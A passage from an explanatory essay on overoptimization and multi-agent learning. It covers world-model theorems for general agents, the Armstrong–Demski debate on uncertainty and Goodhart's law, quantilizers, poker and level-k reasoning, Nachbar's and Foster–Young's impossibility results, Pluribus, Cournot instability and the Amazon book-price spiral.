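A stronger link between ability and knowledge comes from Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*. Their agent can observe the whole of a finite environment, in which each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. They give it goals made up of several steps, up to a maximum of n. For each goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They prove that anyone who knows how such an agent acts for each goal can work out every transition probability P with an error of at most

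√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof uses the agent's choices between two incompatible goals. Suppose a robot can choose between two goals for 100 attempts at opening a door: that the door opens at most 30 times, or that it opens more than 30 times. If the robot is competent, the goal it pursues shows which result is more likely. Repeating the choice with thresholds other than 30 narrows down the probability that the door opens.

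For a transition with a probability of one half, an agent that plans perfectly over 51 steps must have enough information to determine the probability to within 0.1. Reducing that error tenfold requires about a hundred times as many steps. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that plans only one step ahead can choose perfectly for immediate goals without its behaviour revealing any of the probabilities.

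They also tested a simplified version of their procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply to these agents. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The result supports the idea that general ability requires an accurate model, but it still allows the errors that matter most in overoptimization. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the error bound at 51 steps is about 0.006, six times the probability itself, so a very capable agent could still be badly wrong about rare events. Richens and colleagues also assume that the transition probabilities never change, which is unlikely if the environment contains other learning agents. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability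 and Stochasticity* (2026) makes a similar claim for agents that cannot observe everything.

### Can an agent allow for its own uncertainty?

An agent that is unsure of its metric could assign probabilities to many possible goals and choose the action with the highest expected value across them. Stuart Armstrong argued that an agent that properly accounted for all its uncertainty in this way would no longer have a Goodhart problem.

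Abram Demski had made a similar claim about regressional errors but withdrew it in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). He argues that a weighted average of slightly wrong metrics is also slightly wrong. The average may withstand more optimization before it fails, but he sees no reason why it should withstand unlimited optimization.

The correction for luck can fail if the firm is wrong about how much luck varies. If it is sure that luck has variance 1 when the variance is actually 4, the firm will expect to get half of every score but will get a fifth on average. Bayes' rule will not correct this if every hypothesis the firm considers has the wrong variance. Demski would prefer a calibrated learner, which would notice when its estimates are consistently too high. That would deal with most regressional errors, but calibration comes from experience, and an agent has little experience of extreme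 options.

Even if the true goal is among the hypotheses, an agent may still sacrifice it completely. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 40 per cent to the true goal and 30 per cent to each of two others. It can choose a compromise that scores 5 on all three goals, or an action that scores 0 on the true goal and 10 on both of the others. The compromise has an expected value of 5 and the other action has an expected value of 6, so the agent chooses the other action. According to Demski's rough analysis, the agent is guaranteed to take the true goal into account only if it gives that goal a probability above one half.

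Armstrong replied that this depends on the shape of the goals. If a score of 0 on the true goal meant a catastrophe valued at −100, the expected value of the second action would be −34 and the agent would choose the compromise. But the designers would have to know that the goal has this shape and build it in. *When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) also considers the case where returns are proportional and the agent never finds out which goal is right. The agent may then do best to pursue the most likely goal.

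Demski expects that the goals an agent considers fairly likely to be correct will usually overlap, since they are attempts to explain the same evidence, which would make it harder to satisfy some while ruining the rest. One commenter thought uncertainty should help especially against causal errors. Improving the real cause of several metrics tends to raise them all, whereas faking one metric leaves the others unchanged, so an agent that doesn't know which metric is right has a reason to work on the cause.

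The *AISC team report* (2023), from the research programme AI Safety Camp, argues that an agent with ideal beliefs would avoid Goodhart's law as far as its knowledge allowed. No practical agent has such beliefs, because priors are hard to specify, exact calculation may take too long, and the actions that look best are usually ones the agent has little data about. I think this largely settles the disagreement for embedded agents, whose hypotheses are often all false. Representing uncertainty reduces the harm but doesn't make unlimited optimization safe.

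### Choosing at random from the best actions

If unlimited optimization is unsafe, an agent could optimize less. Jessica Taylor proposed one such agent, the quantilizer, in 2016. It starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a human would take in the same job, with their usual probabilities. It ranks these actions by the metric and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to the base probabilities.

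A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks from the top 1 per cent. No action can become more than 100 times as likely as it was in the base distribution. In general, if γ(a) is the base probability of action a and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer, then Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q. For any cost c(a) that is never negative, it follows that

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a) = E_γ[c]/q.

The expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be under the base distribution, even if the agent doesn't know which actions are harmful. If a human would cause a disaster once in a million decisions, the 1 per cent quantilizer will cause one at most once in 10,000.

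When errors are normal, this protection lowers the expected ability of the firm's pick fairly little. Picking at random from the top 1 per cent of scores gives an expected ability of about 1.9, compared with 2.3 for the best of 1,000. When errors are heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues' result about raising the acceptable score applies directly, so shrinking q eventually makes things worse, and the expected value of the goal falls back towards the average as q approaches zero. The cost bound also weakens as q shrinks. Demski likes the idea that an agent can safely optimize harder when it is more certain of its goal, though he doesn't regard quantilizers as a complete solution.

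Manheim accepts that quantilizers can prevent accidental overoptimization and stop an agent from exploiting others. He judges them ineffective against agents that exploit the quantilizer, and against failures that arise from the interaction of many agents, because the bound on a quantilizer's cost is a multiple of the cost of ordinary behaviour, which other agents can raise. Randomizing helps against an opponent who needs to predict the exact action, but an opponent might instead change the actions' consequences. If the opponent made 1 per cent of ordinary actions harmful and ensured that they got the highest scores, a 1 per cent quantilizer would choose a harmful action every time.

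## Can agents learn to predict agents that are predicting them?

An agent has to predict its opponents if they can change the consequences of its actions, and those opponents may be trying to predict it too. Manheim illustrates the difficulty with poker. In Texas Hold'em, each player holds two hidden cards, and players bet in rounds as the dealer turns up five shared cards in stages.

### Cards and bets

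The cards alone allow a huge number of situations. With P players, the number of possible deals is

52! / ((52 − 2P − 5)! · 2^P · 5!).

There are 52!/(52 − 2P − 5)! ways to deal 2P + 5 cards in order. The order of a player's two cards doesn't matter, so the formula divides by 2 once for each player. It divides by 5! because the order of the five shared cards doesn't matter either.

| Players | Possible deals |
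|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 × 10¹² |
| 3 | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ |

(Manheim's paper has 3.3 × 10¹⁵ and 4.1 × 10¹⁸ for three and four players, which is what the formula gives with 2P in place of 2^P. For two players it makes no difference.)

Betting multiplies these numbers. Manheim cites an estimate of about 10¹⁸ for a two-player game with at most three rounds of betting per stage, so betting enlarges the two-player game about as much as adding two more players would. The larger difficulty is that a bet reveals more or less depending on the bettor's strategy.

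Suppose all the cards are out, the pot holds $100 and the opponent bets another $100. The player's hand beats a weak hand and loses to a strong one, and before the bet she thought the opponent had a strong hand with probability 1/3. He always bets when his hand is strong, and he bluffs with a fraction b of his weak hands. By Bayes' rule, the probability that he is bluffing is now

2b / (1 + 2b).

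Calling costs her $100 if he is strong and wins her $200 if he is weak, so she should call if this probability is above 1/3, which happens when b is above 1/4. She can't work out b from the cards, because it depends on what he expects her to do. A bluff wins him $100 if she folds and costs him $100 if she calls. If he thinks she usually folds, he should always bluff. But if he always bluffs, she should always call. If she always calls, he should never bluff, and if he never bluffs, she should fold.

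The loop stops if he bluffs with exactly a quarter of his weak hands and she calls exactly half the time. Neither can then gain by changing, so the two strategies are a Nash equilibrium. Mathematicians solved simplified forms of poker this way before game theory existed as a field, but they allowed only one bet size and no raises. With several stages of betting, a player can also bet low on a strong hand to draw others into committing more money later, so her opponents have to interpret small bets as well as large ones.

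### Simulations that never finish

Matching pennies has the same loop without any cards. Alice and Bob each lay down a coin at the same moment. If the coins match, Alice wins a dollar from Bob; otherwise, he wins a dollar from her. In the only equilibrium, both choose heads or tails with equal probability.

Suppose Alice and Bob are computer programs, and each has the other's source code. Alice runs Bob's program to predict his move, then plays the same move. Bob runs Alice's program and plays the opposite. Alice has to simulate Bob simulating Alice simulating Bob, and so on without end. Neither program ever makes a move. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, compare this to the scene in *The Princess Bride* in which Vizzini tries to deduce which cup Westley has poisoned by considering what Westley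 expects him to think.

Faster computers would not help, because each program is waiting for the other to finish. Matching pennies also has no consistent answer, since Alice's coin can't be both the same as Bob's and the opposite of it. But the simulation would run forever even if an answer existed. If both players won by matching, and each program copied the other, heads for both and tails for both would be consistent outcomes, but the programs would reach neither.

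An agent can end the regress by cutting it off at a fixed depth. In what economists call level-k reasoning, a level-0 player follows some simple habit, and a player at level k plays the best response to a player at level k − 1. If the level-0 habit is to play heads, the players do the following:

| Level | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | heads | heads |
| 1 | heads | tails |
| 2 | tails | tails |
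| 3 | tails | heads |
| 4 | heads | heads |

At level 4 the pattern starts again. Alice at level 2 beats Bob at level 1, because she has modelled him correctly, but she loses to Bob at level 3. Thinking further ahead doesn't bring her closer to a right answer, since the best coin depends on where Bob stops. Rosemarie Nagel found in experiments published in 1995 that people often stop early. Her subjects tried to guess two thirds of the group's average guess, on a scale from 0 to 100. Unlimited reasoning leads to a guess of 0, which would have lost because many first-round guesses were close to 33 or 22, one and two steps of reasoning from 50.

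*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi, 2005) builds this kind of nesting into a general theory of planning. It extends the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in which an agent cannot see the full state of its environment. In the interactive version, the agent also has beliefs about how other agents model the world, including how they model the agent itself. A level-0 agent treats the others as noise, and an agent at level l considers only opponents at lower levels.

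Such an agent can compute its plan in finite time, but the computation grows steeply with each level of nesting. If it considers ten models at each level, nesting them three deep means solving about a thousand ordinary planning problems. It also has to give up realizability, because two agents cannot each be at a lower level than the other. At least one of them therefore faces an opponent outside its hypothesis class, unless that opponent happens to behave like a simpler one.

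### Did game theory cheat?

Game theorists usually avoid the regress by assuming that the players are in a Nash equilibrium. Manheim wrote that game theory "cheated" by assuming the difficulty away. He objected, for example, to the assumption that the players' goals are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. A theorist can replace known goals with a probability distribution over possible goals, but Manheim replied that this only postpones the problem, because the players still need the right distribution, and an opponent's real goal may not be in it.

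Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger proved in 1995 that equilibrium in a two-player game doesn't require common knowledge. If both players are rational, and each knows the other's payoffs, rationality and beliefs, those beliefs form a Nash equilibrium. This doesn't help a player who lacks this knowledge much, though, because her opponent's beliefs are a large part of what she wants to find out.

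A better reply is that players can start out ignorant and learn by playing. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that this can work when the same players repeat the same game forever. Each player knows her own payoffs but needn't know anyone else's, and she sees every past move. She starts with a prior over the strategies the others might be using, updates it by Bayes' rule, and plays a best response to her beliefs, valuing later payoffs less than earlier ones.

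The crucial assumption is the grain of truth, which requires each player's prior to give some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others are actually using. Kalai and Lehrer proved that under this assumption, or a somewhat weaker one, the players' forecasts of future play become accurate and their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

The log-loss bound explains why such a small grain of truth is enough. If Alice gives Bob's true strategy a prior of one in a thousand, her total log loss over the infinite game can exceed that of someone who knew his strategy by at most about 10 bits. Suppose Bob is tossing a fair coin and Alice forecasts heads with 90 per cent probability. Her log loss is then on average about 0.74 bits higher than it would be with the correct forecast, so she can expect to make errors this large in fewer than 14 rounds over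 the whole game.

Once the forecasts are accurate, a best response to them is nearly a best response to what the others really do. But the players may still be wrong about situations that never arise. For example, Alice may never make some move because she wrongly believes that Bob would punish it. Kalai and Lehrer dealt with this by constructing an equilibrium in which such beliefs are correct and play is almost the same.

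Wyeth and colleagues describe a case, due to Kalai and Lehrer, in which the assumption holds. Two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each believes that the other will cooperate until some round t, or until their opponent defects, and then defect in every later round. If t is infinite, the player never defects first. If Alice becomes convinced that Bob will first defect in round 20, her best plan is to start defecting in round 19. Bob already considered this possible, because it is a strategy of the same kind with t = 19. Whatever positive probabilities the players give to the different values of t, each has a best response that the other considered possible.

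### Why best responses escape the class

In that example someone chose the class of strategies to suit the game. Players who knew nothing about each other would want a broader class, but they could not give every strategy positive probability. An infinite game has uncountably many strategies, and a probability distribution can give positive probability to only countably many of them. No other way of forecasting can cover all strategies either, because for any forecasting rule there is an opponent who defies it in every round, just as the road builders defied every map.

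So the players have to leave something out. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed how a natural way of doing this goes wrong. In his example, Alice and Bob play matching pennies, and each thinks the other must be using one of three strategies: always heads, always tails, or a fair coin toss every round. Suppose both assign a prior of 1/2 to the coin toss and 1/4 to each of the other two strategies.

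If Bob's first coin is heads, Alice rules out "always tails" and puts the chance of heads next time at 75 per cent, so she should keep playing heads for as long as Bob does. If his first coin is tails, she should play tails. "Copy Bob's first coin forever" is a best response to her beliefs, but it is not one of the three strategies that Bob considers. Likewise, playing the opposite of Alice's first coin forever is a best response to Bob's beliefs, but Alice has not considered that strategy.

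Suppose both start with heads. From the second round on, Alice plays heads every time and Bob plays tails every time. Bob becomes sure, correctly, that Alice will play heads. After the second round, Alice has seen Bob play one head and one tail, which rules out both constant strategies, so she is certain that he is tossing a fair coin. She stays certain after a thousand tails in a row, losing a dollar each time, because she has no other hypothesis left. She believes every strategy is equally good, so she has no reason to change hers.

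The same can happen when the players' interests agree. If both win by matching, each has good reason to copy the other's first coin. When they start with different coins, they swap and then fail to match in every later round, and each concludes that the other is playing at random.

Adding "copy the first coin" and its opposite to the class would not solve the problem, since the best response to the larger class would be more complicated again. Nachbar proved this for every class that meets a set of conditions he calls neutrality. Roughly, they are that

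- the class does not depend on the payoffs;
- it treats both players, and all their actions, alike;
- if it contains a strategy, it also contains trivial variants, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped;
- giving a player more actions does not remove strategies from the class;
- if it contains a strategy that randomizes, it also contains a deterministic one that the randomizing might have produced.

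Classes defined by a limit on complexity usually qualify, such as all strategies that remember only the last ten rounds, or all strategies that a finite program can carry out. Nachbar proved that for matching pennies and many other games, no beliefs let both players learn to predict every strategy in such a class and also have a best response within it. The result holds for a wider range of two-player games if the players care little enough about the future. It doesn't cover games in which a player has a strategy that is never worse than any other, since that player doesn't need to predict anything.

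Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, gives a clearer version of the argument, based on what he calls an evil twin. For any deterministic strategy s that Alice might use, the evil twin is the strategy in which Bob works out which side of the coin s would play and plays the other. The twin is s with heads and tails swapped, so if s is in the class, the twin is too, by neutrality. If Alice can learn to predict every strategy in the class, then when playing s against its twin she would eventually predict each of Bob's coins, and would do better to match them than to stick to s. So s was not a best response to her beliefs. Randomizing doesn't help her, because if a randomizing strategy were a best response, then so would every deterministic strategy it might have produced, and the class contains one of those.

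Nachbar (1997) concludes in the abstract of his *Econometrica* article that each player will choose a strategy that the opponent "was certain would not be played". His 2003 paper extends the result to players who settle for nearly best responses, so it cannot be avoided by supposing that real players are slightly less than perfectly rational. Oddly, the result also implies that each player is sure she is more sophisticated than the other.

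Nachbar's theorem shows that open-mindedness alone doesn't guarantee learning, not that learning will fail or is even likely to. The theorem's requirement is strong, because players must be able to predict every strategy in the class, including many that no sensible opponent would use. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, proved that only optimal play has to be learnable for play to converge to equilibrium. With this weaker requirement, rational learning is possible in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games such as the one where both players win by matching. Players can also have a large class with a grain of truth if they can consult a reflective oracle, an idealized device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. But no computer program can fully replace such a device.

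### When payoffs are slightly uncertain

Nachbar's result assumes that the players are Bayesians, and it depends on which strategies they consider natural. Foster and Young, in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, removed both restrictions by adding a little uncertainty about payoffs. In their version of matching pennies, the loser buys the winner a treat. Bob buys Alice an ice cream cone if both coins show heads and a milk shake if both show tails. If the coins differ, Alice buys Bob a coke or a bag of chips, depending on who played heads. Neither knows exactly how much the other enjoys each treat.

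Each payoff is the usual one plus a small random amount, drawn once and independently from a continuous distribution between −λ/2 and λ/2. Each player learns only her own amounts. The two then play forever and see every coin. Both are perfectly rational and discount the future by any amount greater than zero. They may forecast by any rule that uses only what they have observed.

A player learns to predict if the average squared gap between her forecasts and the probabilities with which her opponent plays each coin tends to zero, so she may still make occasional bad forecasts. Foster and Young proved that if λ is small enough, then for almost every draw of the payoffs, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict and the players' behavior does not come close to a Nash equilibrium.

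The reason is easiest to see if the players care only about the current round. Suppose Bob values a win with tails at 1.03, a win with heads at 0.98 and a loss at −1. If he thinks Alice will play heads with probability p, then heads and tails are equally good for him when

−p + 0.98(1 − p) = 1.03p − (1 − p),

which gives p = 1.98/4.01, or about 49.377 per cent. If his forecast is even slightly higher, he will play tails for certain, and if it is slightly lower, he will play heads. After any number of rounds there are only finitely many histories he could have seen, so only finitely many forecasts he could be making. The chance that one of them exactly hits a number drawn from a continuous range is zero. Alice is in the same position, so neither ever tosses a coin.

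But if neither randomizes, they can't both predict well. Suppose Bob's past play has alternated, so Alice forecasts tails and plays tails. If Bob predicts her well, he foresees this and plays heads, which makes her forecast wrong. If he doesn't foresee it, his own forecast was wrong. Whenever Alice acts on a forecast to profit from it, she also gives Bob evidence that helps him learn to defeat her forecasts.

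James Jordan had used a similar argument in 1993 for players who ignore the future. The argument is harder to make for patient players, who might follow elaborate, predictable plans that involve no coin tosses. Foster and Young suppose that both players predict well for a long stretch. Each can average nearly zero by tossing a fair coin, and one player's gain is almost exactly the other's loss, so both must expect close to zero. If Alice were then almost sure to play heads in some round, Bob would foresee it, win that round and toss a fair coin from then on, which would give him clearly more than zero. So both must randomize in every round of the stretch. Alice would randomize in every round only if playing heads throughout were worth exactly as much to her as playing tails throughout. If all but one of the numbers that determine her payoffs are fixed, at most one value of the remaining number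 makes the two equal, and the probability of drawing that value is zero.

The theorem is consistent with Kalai and Lehrer's. If both players had a grain of truth, both would learn to predict, so for almost all payoffs at least one of them lacks it. According to the abstract of the published article, *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), substantial errors occur a positive fraction of the time, which could be small. The result is weaker for games that are not like matching pennies. For any finite game whose payoffs have normally distributed errors, Foster and Young prove only that prediction has some chance of failing, since the errors could turn the game into one like matching pennies.

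Suppose Alice and Bob play matching pennies, and each assumes the other will keep playing heads and tails as often as before and plays the best response. Each player's share of heads then approaches the equilibrium share, although neither ever randomizes. An observer who only counted heads would notice nothing wrong and conclude that they had learned the equilibrium.

The result also relies on players being exactly rational. An exactly rational player who expects to earn a millionth of a dollar more from tails has to play tails every time, whereas one who ignored such tiny differences could toss a coin. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* studies players who are almost rational in this way. They keep a hypothesis about their opponents until recent play contradicts it, then adopt another. Other learning rules use no model of the opponent.

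### Pluribus

A player can also do well without predicting the opponent. In ordinary matching pennies, Alice can guarantee herself an average of zero by tossing a fair coin, without knowing what Bob will do. In any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy gives a similar guarantee. Two-player poker is such a game. By the time Manheim wrote, researchers had essentially solved a version with fixed bet sizes and built a program that beat top professionals at the version where bet sizes vary.

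The guarantee disappears with three or more players, because two opponents can together do a third player harm that neither could do alone. Strategies from different equilibria also may not form an equilibrium when combined. Suppose several people each choose a spot on a circle and want to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but if each person picks a spot from a different even spacing, the resulting spots may not be evenly spaced.

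In July 2019, three months after Manheim's paper appeared, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm published *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, which describes Pluribus, a program that played six-player no-limit Texas Hold'em. They did not claim that its strategy was an equilibrium. Pluribus first played against copies of itself, starting from random play and using no records of human games. After a simulated hand, it checked how much each alternative action would have earned against the copies and chose the more profitable ones more often in later hands. To keep the game manageable, it grouped similar hands together and considered at most 14 bet sizes at a time. This stage took eight days on a 64-core server, and Brown and Sandholm estimated its cost at about $150 at cloud prices.

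During a real game, Pluribus improved on this rough strategy by searching a few moves ahead. The search let each player choose among four ways of playing after that point, rather than assuming one fixed way: the rough strategy, and versions of it that leaned towards folding, calling or raising. Pluribus also worked out what it would do with every pair of cards it might be holding, so that its bets would not give away the pair it had.

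It therefore had a crude model of its opponents. It inferred their likely cards from their bets as if they were following the strategy it had computed for them, and it did not learn the habits of individual players.

In the main test, thirteen professionals, each of whom had won more than a million dollars at poker, took turns playing five at a time against one copy of Pluribus, for 10,000 hands over 12 days. After a statistical correction to reduce the effect of luck, Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind (a forced bet of $100) per hand, or nearly $5. The standard error was about half that, so the evidence that Pluribus was ahead is fairly strong, but its exact margin is uncertain. In a second test, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15 thousandths.

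None of this contradicts the theorems of Nachbar and of Foster and Young, which show that rational players have no general way of learning to predict each other while playing best responses. Pluribus wasn't designed to do either. Brown and Sandholm measured its winnings, not the accuracy of its forecasts. Its opponents were people, who make mistakes and can't calculate a balanced strategy at the table. It had no guarantee against opponents in general in six-player poker, so the evidence for it is those 20,000 hands.

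Playing without a model of the individual opponent also has a disadvantage. In the bluffing example, if a player calls half the time, her opponent can't gain by bluffing more or less often. But if he never bluffs, she loses $100 every time she calls. If she knew he never bluffed, she could fold whenever he bet and save an average of $50 each time.

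## Do agents that keep adapting to each other settle down?

Pluribus worked out its basic strategy by playing copies of itself and adjusting after every hand. Many agents with small models learn similarly, starting with a simple rule and adjusting it after seeing what the others do. Each adjustment changes the situation for the other agents, so agents that would settle on a strategy immediately if the others stopped adjusting may never settle while they all keep adapting.

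### Firms that react to each other

Suppose n firms sell the same product, and its price exceeds the cost of making it by 2 − Q, where Q is their total output. If a firm's rivals produce R, it earns q(2 − R − q) by producing q. This profit is zero when q is 0 or 2 − R, and highest halfway between, at 1 − R/2. The firm doesn't know what its rivals will do next, so it assumes they will repeat last month's output and produces 1 − R/2, with R equal to that output.

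More generally, let each of n agents set its action to 1 minus k times the sum of the others' last actions:

xᵢ(t + 1) = 1 − k Σ xⱼ(t), summed over every j except i.

For the firms, k is 1/2. An agent whose neighbours keep their actions fixed reaches its best action in one step and stays there. The agents also have an equilibrium, in which each chooses 1/(1 + k(n − 1)) and none can do better by changing only its own action.

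Suppose the agents all start a distance d above the equilibrium. For each agent, the others' total is too high by (n − 1)d, so its next action is too low by k(n − 1)d. Every round multiplies the distance by −k(n − 1), so the agents settle only if k(n − 1) < 1. Unequal starting points hardly matter when k is below 1, because the gap between any two agents shrinks to k times its size each round and they soon act almost identically.

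With k = 1/2, a starting output of 0.6 for every firm, and zero in place of any negative output, the firms produce the following:

| Firms | Equilibrium | Start | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.675 | 0.663 | 0.669 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Economists usually credit this result to a 1960 note by R. D. Theocharis. Puu (2006) points out in *Rational Expectations and the Cournot-Theocharis Problem* that Tord Palander had already stated the condition in 1939, and for more general reactions.

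The four firms end up shutting down every other month. In the other months they produce 4 units in total, twice the break-even amount, so they all sell at a loss. At the equilibrium, each would have earned a steady profit. This is a multi-agent failure by Manheim's definition, because the firms' rule would work well against steady rivals but loses money when the rivals use it too.

A firm could not have found the instability by checking its own model, which has the right demand, costs and reply to any given output of its rivals. If an engineer tested the firm's rule while holding its rivals' output constant, the firm's output would settle immediately. The instability depends on k(n − 1), which a firm could work out only by modelling its rivals as agents who are also adapting.

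More firms can settle when they affect each other less. *Theocharis Problem Reconsidered in Differentiated Oligopoly* (Matsumoto and Szidarovszky, 2014) considers products that are only partial substitutes. If a rival's extra unit lowers a firm's price half as much as the firm's own extra unit does, k falls to 1/4. Four firms then converge, five oscillate and six diverge.

Slower adjustment also helps, as Fisher showed in 1961. If each firm moves only a fraction s of the way towards its best reply, every round multiplies the distance from equilibrium by 1 − s(1 + k(n − 1)). Four firms with k = 1/2 that move half way each month have a factor of −0.25, so they settle quickly. A hundred such firms would have to move less than 4 per cent of the way each month to settle. How fast a firm can safely adjust therefore depends on how many others are adapting, which the firm's model again leaves out.

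These results assume that all firms use the same rule. According to the abstract of *Local stability of the Cournot solution with increasing heterogeneous competitors* (2015), extra competitors may make stability easier to achieve if firms use different rules.

### Learning the cycle

Firms whose forecasts failed every month would presumably notice. In the four-firm cycle, a firm that spotted the two-month pattern could open while its rivals were shut and have the market to itself. Puu asks what happens if all the firms spot the pattern and each responds to what its rivals did two months ago instead of last month.

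The odd and even months then become separate sequences, each alternating between zero and full output. For example, the firms might be shut for two months and then open for two, so the actual cycle now lasts four months. If they learn this cycle, they produce an eight-month one.

Puu proves that they can never catch up in this way. Suppose the firms correctly expected a cycle of T months. Each would produce its best reply to what its rivals produced T months ago, which is also what they are producing now. But the firms can all make their best replies to each other's current output only at the equilibrium, where output doesn't change.

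Puu concludes that, in markets like this, economists should not assume "rational expectations", meaning that agents correctly foresee the results of their own and others' actions. I think this goes further than the proof, which shows that firms can't learn to escape a cycle by matching its length. Four firms that all expected an output of 0.4, and produced it, would still be right.

### Two booksellers on Amazon

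In a real case from 2011, there were only two agents, and each did a single multiplication. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen describes how a member of his laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology. Fifteen used copies were listed from $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

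Eisen watched both prices and worked out the rules. A seller called profnath set its price once a day at 0.9983 times the price of the other seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. The product of the two multipliers is about 1.268, so both prices rose by nearly 27 per cent a day and doubled about every three days. At that rate, a price of $135 passes $23 million in 51 days.

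The price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, presumably because a person had noticed, and bordeebook's followed, dropping to $134.97.

Each rule would make sense if the other seller's price were fixed. Profnath apparently had a copy and wanted to price it just below bordeebook's. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy and relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer at a price that would cover the cost of getting the book from someone else. Each seller used the other's price as a metric for what the book was worth. Neither rule had an upper limit or accounted for what a buyer would pay, and neither allowed for the other price depending on its own.

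The sellers, unlike the firms, had no equilibrium except a price of zero. If bordeebook had added only a tenth of a per cent, the product of the two multipliers would have been just below 1 and both prices would have fallen slowly.

Manheim cites the case to show that runaway dynamics can occur even in very simple systems. It is good evidence for that because the prices followed the two multipliers for a week, although we can only guess at the sellers' motives. He lists it with failures in which agents jointly cross a threshold, but it involved no threshold. The harm was slight, since the sellers lost at most a few weeks in which they might have sold a book.

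### Forecasters who retrain on each other's effects

The effects of several predictors can add up in the same way. When a single traffic service keeps announcing the last jam rate, its announcements will converge if drivers respond weakly enough.

Suppose three services do this, each with its own users, and the bridge jams with probability 1 − 0.4(p₁ + p₂ + p₃). If two of them kept their forecasts fixed, the third's error would shrink to 40 per cent of its previous size each time it retrained. But when all three retrain together, the error grows by 20 per cent each time, because the jam rate responds to all three forecasts. Each service could therefore test its own retraining and find it safe even though the group is unstable.

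The number of services matters here only because each one adds to the total response. If a hundred services shared the same drivers, and those drivers reacted to the average forecast with a strength of 0.4, the services would converge as fast as one would alone.

### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

Agents that gradually do more of what has worked can behave less regularly than any of these. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, studied two players who learn rock-paper-scissors. If a player chooses move i with frequency xᵢ, then

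rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ × (payoff of i against the opponent's current mix − the player's average payoff).

A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. In the main version, a tie gives one player ε and the other −ε. Sato and colleagues give the example of two broadcasters who compete for a time slot. The audience prefers sport to news, news to drama and drama to sport, and when both show the same thing, it prefers one broadcaster's version.

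The only equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, but the learners don't approach it. When ε = 0, their frequencies circle it in regular orbits. At larger values of ε, some orbits become chaotic, meaning that two runs that start almost alike diverge exponentially. Sato and colleagues list results for five starting points, of which three led to chaos at ε = 0.25 and four at ε = 0.5. Regular and chaotic orbits lie so close together that nobody can tell in advance which kind a starting point will produce.

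Over time, each player still averages the same payoff as at the equilibrium. But the payoffs vary more along the way, so a cautious player would prefer the equilibrium.

Sato and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that sufficiently sophisticated learners will either reach equilibrium or become chaotic. If Bob's frequencies followed a regular orbit, Alice could extrapolate it and beat him, which suggests that regular orbits occur only when learners are too crude to look for patterns.

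People don't play the equilibrium very exactly either. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) paired their subjects at random for repeated rounds and found that the group's play kept cycling. Mistakes may help play settle down. In the models of *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty, 2023), random errors sometimes suppress the chaos and lead learners to the equilibrium.

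### Games with many moves

Rock-paper-scissors could be a special case. To find out what is typical, Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated two-player games at random, with 50 moves for each player. Every move i has a score Qᵢ, which its player updates each round:

new Qᵢ = (1 − α) × old Qᵢ + payoff of i against the opponent's current mix.

The player then chooses each move with a probability proportional to exp(βQᵢ). A large α means a short memory, and a large β means a small advantage in score makes a move much more likely.

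Learning mostly converged when memories were short and the game was close to zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain was mostly the other's loss. When memories were long and the two players' payoffs were unrelated, the strategies usually cycled or became chaotic. In the most complex cases, a move could be very likely for a short while and then drop to a probability as low as 10⁻⁷². The players' total payoff had quiet periods broken by bursts of large changes, much as prices do in financial markets.

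A learner could in principle notice a simple cycle and exploit it. Galla and Farmer point out that this becomes hopeless when the chaos has many dimensions, because finding a pattern takes too much data. They conjecture that some games are unlearnable by any method that works from past play, but they tested only one family of learning rules. Experimental estimates suggest that real people's memory and responsiveness may lie near or inside the chaotic range, though most of those experiments used games with few moves.

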